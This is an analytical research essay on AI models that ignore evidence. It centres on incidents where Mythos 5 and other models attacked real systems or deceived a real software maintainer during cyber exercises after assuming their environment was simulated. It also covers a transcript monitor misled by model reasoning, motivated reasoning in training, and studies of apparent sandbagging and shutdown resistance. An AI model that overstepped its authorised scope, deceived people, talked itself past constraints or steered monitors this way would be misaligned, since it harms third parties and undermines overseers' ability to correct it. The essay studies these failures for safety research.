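Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going largely because it was already under way. To test this, the researchers added a user message near harmful actions to remind the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the point where it continued.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
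|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the transcript three turns later, so the model still had access to it. Anthropic calls this a *momentum effect* and reports the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. It also suspects that momentum shaped how the models interpreted new evidence.

The experiment changes two things at once, because an older reminder is also one the model has apparently already disregarded. A language model tends to continue a transcript as it has been going, so after three turns of carrying on, it may treat the reminder as something to ignore. Filling those turns with harmless work would show whether age alone weakens a reminder. Either way, the model's earlier actions have become an input that competes with its instructions. The copycat policies that learned to repeat a demonstrator's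 previous action had a similar weakness.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing to find the flag on its assigned target, it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It wrote that the company's site was real, but assumed the site was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

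Asked at various points in the attack, Opus 4.7 said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. Anthropic then edited the transcript to change either how real the company looked or whether the model had permission:

| Added to the transcript | Any action on the real system | Action that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
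| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 was already treating the company as real, so the record added no new information, and its decision depended on permission instead. A tester who had tried only the second row might wrongly conclude that it ignored the evidence. The model's fault was that it almost never checked whether it had permission. When the researchers reran key moments, its reasoning raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of runs.

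When asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Pointed questions can prompt concessions, as the experiments on sycophancy showed, but here the concessions were correct.

The early version of Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.7 in this respect. It never called its surroundings simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning steps it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. It had also tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. Anthropic has examined this incident in less depth than the others.

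### The internal research model

Only the internal research model spent much effort testing whether the internet it had reached was real. After its assigned target shut down partway through the run, it deliberated for roughly 50,000 tokens. Some evidence was mixed. For example, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

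During this deliberation, the internal model classed 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, 38% as pointing to a simulation, and most of the rest as ambiguous. A separate copy that saw each piece of evidence alone classed 66% as pointing to a real system. This gap is narrower than the one for Mythos 5, partly because the internal model was considering the question at the time. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of runs.

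Later the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. In replays from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers replaced the company with a fictitious one, so the real name did have some effect. The rate rose to 100% when they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

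A low rate of stopping can add up over a long run. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 43%. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if the model keeps the same mistaken conclusion throughout, it might never stop.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end the exercise without penalty if a technical failure had made the task impossible. The model took this option within four turns in every replay that started when it found its target gone, and within ten turns in 40% of replays that started from its deliberation about the internet. It therefore seems to have misread the evidence partly because it had no acceptable way to stop. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous signs that the systems were real, it never attacked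 them, but it always looked for simulated ones that might hold the flag.

### Unstated doubts and a misled monitor

The models may have had doubts that they didn't write down. Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. A second tool found activity associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

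This is weak evidence because the translation tool can produce false translations and the second tool showed only a small difference. The translation tool also described some of Mythos 5's answers as building a justification for continuing, but this may only restate the answers, which did argue that the model could continue. Anthropic treats neither result as decisive.

The written reasoning did mislead another system. Anthropic tested a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed it and left the tool calls and results. This channel ablation had an unusual outcome, because the monitor did better with less information. When it could read the reasoning, it gave more weight to the model's account of the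 situation than to the record of its actions.

Removing the reasoning would not always help. The monitor would have caught the internal research model's attack, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched training records for mild cases of biased reasoning, in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The share of episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in Mythos 5's reward training to 2.0% late in it, and stayed near 2.5% in two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If stronger optimization pressure had simply pushed the models towards biased reasoning, the share should have risen as reward training went on.

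Anthropic also ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each and had a model grade how biased the reasoning was, from 1 (least) to 10. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in reward training to 1.7 at the end, and Mythos 5.1 finished at 1.6. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and most older models scored somewhat higher. In a separate simulated exercise, however, Mythos 5 took harmful actions far more often than those older models, so biased reasoning as graded here can't by itself explain its behavior.

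The content of training seems to matter more than the amount. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reward training, when it averaged 5.2, and trained it with a wider range of tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. In some tasks of this kind, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible and the model earns reward only for accepting failure. The resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released one. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy, a decision it now considers a mistake.

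No single root cause emerged. One possible cause is that many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right, and signs of a real system are of little use during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was simulated, and it was right about the simulation. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure, but it hasn't tested the idea in isolation.

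The falling rates are strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that more reward training always produces more biased reasoning. Reward training may still contribute, because the searches could find only bias that a model wrote out, and a stable rate could result from some tasks rewarding the behaviour while others discourage it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

A separate incident occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that had deliberately given models internet access for a security exercise. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs as going beyond the exercise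 and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run for AISI from just before a harmful step. They replaced the transcript with a summary and removed misleading words such as "persona" from it. They also added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. A simulator supplied the tool results. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification and separately asked the model what it thought of the situation.

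With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more than half the time that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

These results look inconsistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which models abandoned the original plan after one plain statement. The momentum effect may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while AISI put its clarifications inside a long summary of work already in progress. AISI also counted preparation for an attack as continuing, and the two experiments replayed different incidents.

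Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models, including Mythos 5, often continued under conditions in which, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never continued. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The researchers also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 took the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot or a planted target. A human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it does not help distinguish a real maintainer from a simulated one.

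All the invalid arguments favored a simulation over a real maintainer, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as a sign of motivated reasoning. They suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they call their evidence for this indirect. The pattern is partly a result of the test's design, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments were therefore more likely to favor a simulation. A matching case with a simulated maintainer would show whether Mythos 5 makes equally bad arguments that the maintainer is real when they don't help it finish the task.

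### Whether newer models weigh evidence better

Both organisations also built simulated exercises to compare models. Their rates differ widely:

| Model | Severely harmful act in Anthropic's exercise | Tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic counted a broader range of acts, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 was far above the newer models in both sets of results, but neither set shows how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

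The newer models may have improved because they weigh evidence better, or because they are better at recognising a test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs, but much more often in the newer Claude models' reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not conclude that better alignment explains the drop in attacks. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

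Simulated exercises are poorly suited to testing whether a model concludes that its environment is simulated because of the evidence or because the conclusion is convenient. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, but they were right, so either explanation fits. Replaying the real transcripts avoids part of this problem, but the newer model then has to continue from actions another model took. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay from Mythos 5's decision point and in almost none from the internal research model's, so the result depends heavily on which transcript it continues.

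The evidence also comes from a few real incidents, and both organisations used language models to classify most of the outputs. Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions of a transcript more than any single percentage, because a grader's mistakes would affect both versions alike.

METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is sharing its own transcripts with the group. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's view of a different document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report.

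## Is ignoring evidence a failure of alignment or of ability?

Anthropic classifies its models' behavior in these incidents as misalignment, although it found no goal beyond the exercise each model had been given. One could object that a model that explains away a genuine certificate is just bad at weighing evidence, and that nothing is wrong with what it is trying to do.

### The argument from correction

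There is an argument for treating neglected evidence as an alignment problem even when nobody suspects a hostile goal:

1. People correct a deployed system through its observations, such as instructions, warnings, error messages and refusals.
2. Nobody can correct a policy through a channel to which it does not respond.
3. Training can remove a policy's response to a channel while its scores stay high.
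4. So a policy can keep doing what its developers would reject, despite their corrections, without having a hostile goal.

The claim about how people correct systems has exceptions. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models a shutdown request that normally works because the agent decides to obey, but that can also bypass this decision, as when someone pulls a robot's plug. Cutting the power works even on a policy that ignores all its observations. But someone has to notice the problem in time, and unplugging a robot only stops it and can't redirect it to a different aisle. The claim is therefore safest for corrections meant to leave the system running.

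The claim about unresponsive channels is close to true by definition, but it is easy to misjudge whether a policy responds. Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient if

P(agent shuts down | do(request shutdown)) = 1

They also define a weaker condition, under which the agent never fails to shut down after a request that actually occurs. A robot that nobody has ever told to stop meets this condition, so a record with no failures is not evidence of obedience if it contains no requests. The argument applies to each channel separately, since a policy that ignores warning lamps may still obey its operator.

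### Response incentives

The claim about training needs the most support. The agents in the T-maze and Galozy's agents show that training can weaken a response. Everitt and colleagues provide a way to predict when training gives a policy any incentive to respond. They draw the task as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows stand for causal effects and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes when it decides.

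The warehouse robot's diagram has four nodes: the state of the aisle, the lamp, the robot's decision and the reward. The aisle affects the lamp, the robot observes the lamp, and both the decision and the aisle affect the reward.

A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a test for whether a diagram with a single decision allows a response incentive on a variable X. It does so exactly when three conditions hold:

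- A path of arrows leads from X to something the agent observes.
- A path of arrows leads from the decision to the reward.
- The diagram allows that observation to carry information about the reward, even for someone who knows the decision and everything else the agent observes.

The state of the aisle meets all three conditions. It affects the lamp, the decision affects the reward, and a lit lamp gives information about the damage continuing would do.

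Now suppose engineers train the robot in a simulator that lights the lamp but doesn't model collisions. The arrow from the aisle to the reward disappears, so the lamp no longer gives any information about the reward and the last condition fails. Continuing always earns 1 and halting earns 0, so the optimal policy is to drive past the lit lamp. Training will push the robot towards that policy even if it initially tended to halt.

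A warning can also fail to matter because it never appears. If the aisle was safe on every training run, the robot's score doesn't depend on what it would do under a lit lamp, so a policy that would halt and one that would drive on score equally well. Which policy training produces then depends on the network's starting point and on how it generalises. The diagram still keeps all its arrows and passes the test, because it shows which incentives a task's structure permits, not whether the actual probabilities create one. Everitt and colleagues also note that the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is.

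The method describes optimal policies, but real networks can keep using inputs they don't need, as the agents trained on arcade games did. This is compatible with the argument, which requires only that training *can* remove a response. The argument therefore doesn't explain why a particular system ignored a particular warning, and *Model Incrimination* points out that a concerning action can come from confusion.

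### When the system lacks the ability

A policy might ignore evidence because it is unable to use it. To test this, one can show the policy the evidence on its own and ask what it means, prompt the policy to take the evidence into account, and then fine-tune it on a few examples. If the policy fails every time, the best explanation is a lack of ability.

Some definitions count a policy's failure to use its observations as misalignment if a little help is enough to correct it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes the programming model Codex, calls a model *intent misaligned* if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations that call for A from those that call for B. A model also counts as capable if it needs prompting, light fine-tuning or edits to the network to do these things. When a prompt contained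 subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could, and this gap grew with model size.

By this standard, the robot model π0.5 is at least partly misaligned, though few people would call it hostile. It found moved objects far more often with its direct pathway blocked, so it had an ability that it mostly did not use.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misalignment more narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. The harm must come from reasons inside the system that the designers would not endorse, even if only a probe could reveal those reasons. If a system tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral, it has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. A policy that fails to account for a lamp outside its camera's frame makes a similar mistake. The failure is harder to classify if the network encodes the lamp but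 doesn't use that information, because the information is inside the system but isn't one of the reasons for its action.

It seems more useful to ask whether a light intervention gets the policy to use the evidence. If it does, the problem is the policy's priorities; otherwise, the developers need to teach it a skill. This distinction is less clear in long tasks. Copies of Mythos 5 recognised most signs of a real system when they saw them one at a time, but weighing such signs hundreds of actions into a plan may be a separate ability. A fair test would leave the evidence in the full transcript and add only a request to weigh it.

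### When discounting the evidence is rational

Some evidence should be ignored. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns what a person wants from that person's orders. They prove that the best such robot always obeys if and only if the person always gives the best order. In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

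Rational discounting predicts that the response will change with the reliability of the evidence and with the stakes. With the earlier rewards (1 for continuing safely, −10 for continuing into danger), the robot should halt whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 11. Suppose the aisle is safe on 99.9% of runs, and the lamp lights in every unsafe run and in 5% of safe ones:

| Situation | Chance of danger when the lamp is lit | Chance above which halting is better | Best action |
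|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2% | 9.1% | Continue |
| False alarms cut to 0.5% of safe runs | 17% | 9.1% | Halt |
| Damage raised from 10 to 100 | 2% | 1.0% | Halt |

A robot that learns of these changes and halts in the last two situations is weighing the evidence. One that drives on in all three is ignoring it, though that may have been sensible when the robot was trained. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws a related distinction by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Likewise, reinforcement learning adapts a policy to its environment, but the finished policy is usually fixed. The rational discounting can therefore happen during training and produce a robot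 that cannot reconsider.

Sound reasoning from a poor model of the person is also dangerous. Suppose a robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and assumes that its owner's satisfaction rises or falls in proportion to speed. Medium speed is then never the single best choice, so the robot has no reason to obey an order to drive at medium speed, however often the owner repeats it. Milli and colleagues find that robots whose models leave out something people care about obey less than they should, while robots whose models include irrelevant features obey more. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience while these models are imperfect.

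### When the evidence doesn't bear on the goal

A system may also interpret the evidence correctly but not act on it because it has no bearing on the system's goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to deliver boxes has no reason to stop for a lamp that means people are in the aisle.

The test is to make the same lamp matter to the goal the robot is suspected of pursuing. If the robot learns that a lit lamp means oil that would topple its boxes, and then stops when the lamp is lit, it can read the lamp, and its earlier behaviour came from what it was pursuing. If it drives into the oil, the delivery goal doesn't explain much of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to influence an outcome or just happens to influence it.

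### Two agents and one stop signal

Imagine two agents that are sorting files when a stop code arrives. The first never learned to read the code, which appeared in its training only among harmless status messages. The second reads the code but calculates that continuing is better. Finishing is worth 1, minus a penalty of 0.3 for ignoring the code, which leaves a reward of 0.7, while stopping early is worth 0.4. Both agents keep sorting, so a single test can't distinguish them.

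| Change to the test | Agent that never learned the code | Agent that calculates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Continues | Continues |
| Plain words, "stop now", replace the code | Stops, if it learned to obey those words | Continues |
| The penalty for ignoring the code rises to 0.8 | Continues | Stops, since 0.2 is less than 0.4 |
| Stopping early earns full credit | Continues | Stops |
| The agent can cheaply block such codes in advance | Has no reason to | Blocks them, if this avoids the penalty |

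The experimenter has to announce the new penalty, and the first agent may learn what the code means from the announcement. In a null edit, the experimenter would announce a penalty for ignoring some unrelated code.

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya changed wording in this way to test a real model, DeepSeek R1. They told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. It could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looks like an attempt to secure its own deployment. The instructions could also be read as a request to score low. When Gerson and Aditya made the user's intent clearer and left the consequences in place, the rate fell to 4.2%. If the model had been scoring low to get deployed, it should have kept doing so, because high scores would still have prevented deployment.

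Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* similarly reports that models stopped resisting shutdown once their instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. A reader replied that the models may still have reasoned that shutdown would get in the way of their task, and merely given explicit instructions more weight. I think the experiment does leave this possibility open, because a clearer instruction changes both what the model knows about the user's wishes and what a model that values following instructions stands to gain. Varying the stakes separately would help tell the two explanations apart.

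An edit that doesn't change a model's behavior is also ambiguous, because other evidence may be hiding the effect of what was removed. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson studied a model that often added warnings to a funding email after discovering that the company's product was used to surveil an ethnic minority. Removing the ethical content cut the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, and the rate approached zero only when they removed several concerns together. Some concerns had a visible effect only after stronger ones were removed. The model's stated reasons were a poor guide to what influenced it, since the ethical content had the largest effect but wasn't the reason the model cited most.

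Mythos 5 fits neither column of the table. More signs that the target was real changed its writing but not its actions, though one plain notice ended its original plan.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Two better-known failures can look like ignoring evidence. In *reward hacking*, the policy exploits a flaw in the reward. In *goal misgeneralization*, which can happen even when the reward is correct, the policy learns a different goal that coincided with the intended one in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a faulty objective and a badly generalized goal can occur together.

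| Failure | Is the reward at fault? | Reward earned when the situation changes | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes | Stays high if the fault remains | A better reward |
| Goal misgeneralization | Not necessarily | Low, while the policy does well at some other goal | Training cases in which the two goals conflict |
| Neglected evidence | Not necessarily | Low when the evidence matters, whether or not another goal fits | Training cases in which the evidence changes the best action |

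The last two overlap. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end. This behavior shows both a misgeneralized goal (go right) and neglect of a visible coin. The neglect was only partial, because the agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often they missed it.

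Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When they gave it a partner that always went in the wrong order, the agent kept following and kept losing reward, although its observations included its recent reward. The partner had been reliable in training, so the agent had little need to check the reward. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which they count as a failure of capability.

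Other neglect involves no goal worth the name. The radiology model that answered "yes" to every question about an X-ray was not competently pursuing anything. This matters for attempts to infer goals from consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same task and split its error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that recurs on every run, which they associate with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and variance is the error that changes from run to run. They found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer. They infer that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

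Suppose a robot wrongly drives past a lit lamp in 98% of runs. If each wrong action scores 1 and each right one 0, the error is 0.98, the squared bias is 0.98² ≈ 0.96, and the variance is 0.02, so almost all of the error is bias. The low variance shows that the failure is systematic but not what causes it, since an ingrained habit, a blind spot and a hostile plan could all produce the same figures.

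The diagnosis matters because the wrong remedy can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a model of how the world works. Improving that model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the policy has the wrong goal, it will pursue that goal more competently. Teaching the stop code to the agent that couldn't read it would probably solve the problem, while teaching the calculating agent more about stop codes might only help it block them.

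### The danger of responding to everything

A policy that responds to every input may be easier to correct than one that neglects some of them, but anyone who can write to an input channel could also steer it. The agents that repeated errors from corrupted tools are an example of this weakness.

Suppose the aisle is safe on 95% of runs, and a prankster lights the lamp on some of the safe ones. Always obeying the lamp prevents 0.50 of expected damage per run, but each needless stop loses 1. If the prankster lights it on more than about 53% of safe runs, a robot that always obeys does worse than one that ignores the lamp. Ignoring it is still a poor solution, because the robot then hits the obstacles the lamp warns about. It would do better to check the aisle with a second sensor or require a signal that a prankster can't forge.

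How much an agent should trust an input also depends on what the agent would do in response. A false order to stop usually wastes time, while a false grant of permission can lead to a break-in, so it makes sense for an agent to stop on weak evidence but require strong evidence before exceeding its instructions. This doesn't always hold when stopping is itself dangerous, such as for a car on a motorway.

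Designers may also want a policy not to respond to something informative. In Everitt and colleagues' example of predicting university applicants' grades, race affects which high school an applicant attends. The predictor sees the school but not the applicant's race, and the diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race. Hiding the school removes the incentive but presumably makes the predictions less accurate. A policy that was as sensitive as possible to useful evidence would respond to race in this way, which the university does not want.

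A test for correct weighting must vary the reliability of the evidence, how serious a mistake would be, and who is entitled to give the instruction. Carey and Everitt show that perfect obedience does not guarantee that a system benefits its user. The user must also ask for a shutdown whenever one is needed, and shutting down must not itself do harm. When nobody is watching, the system has to recognise from the evidence that it should stop.
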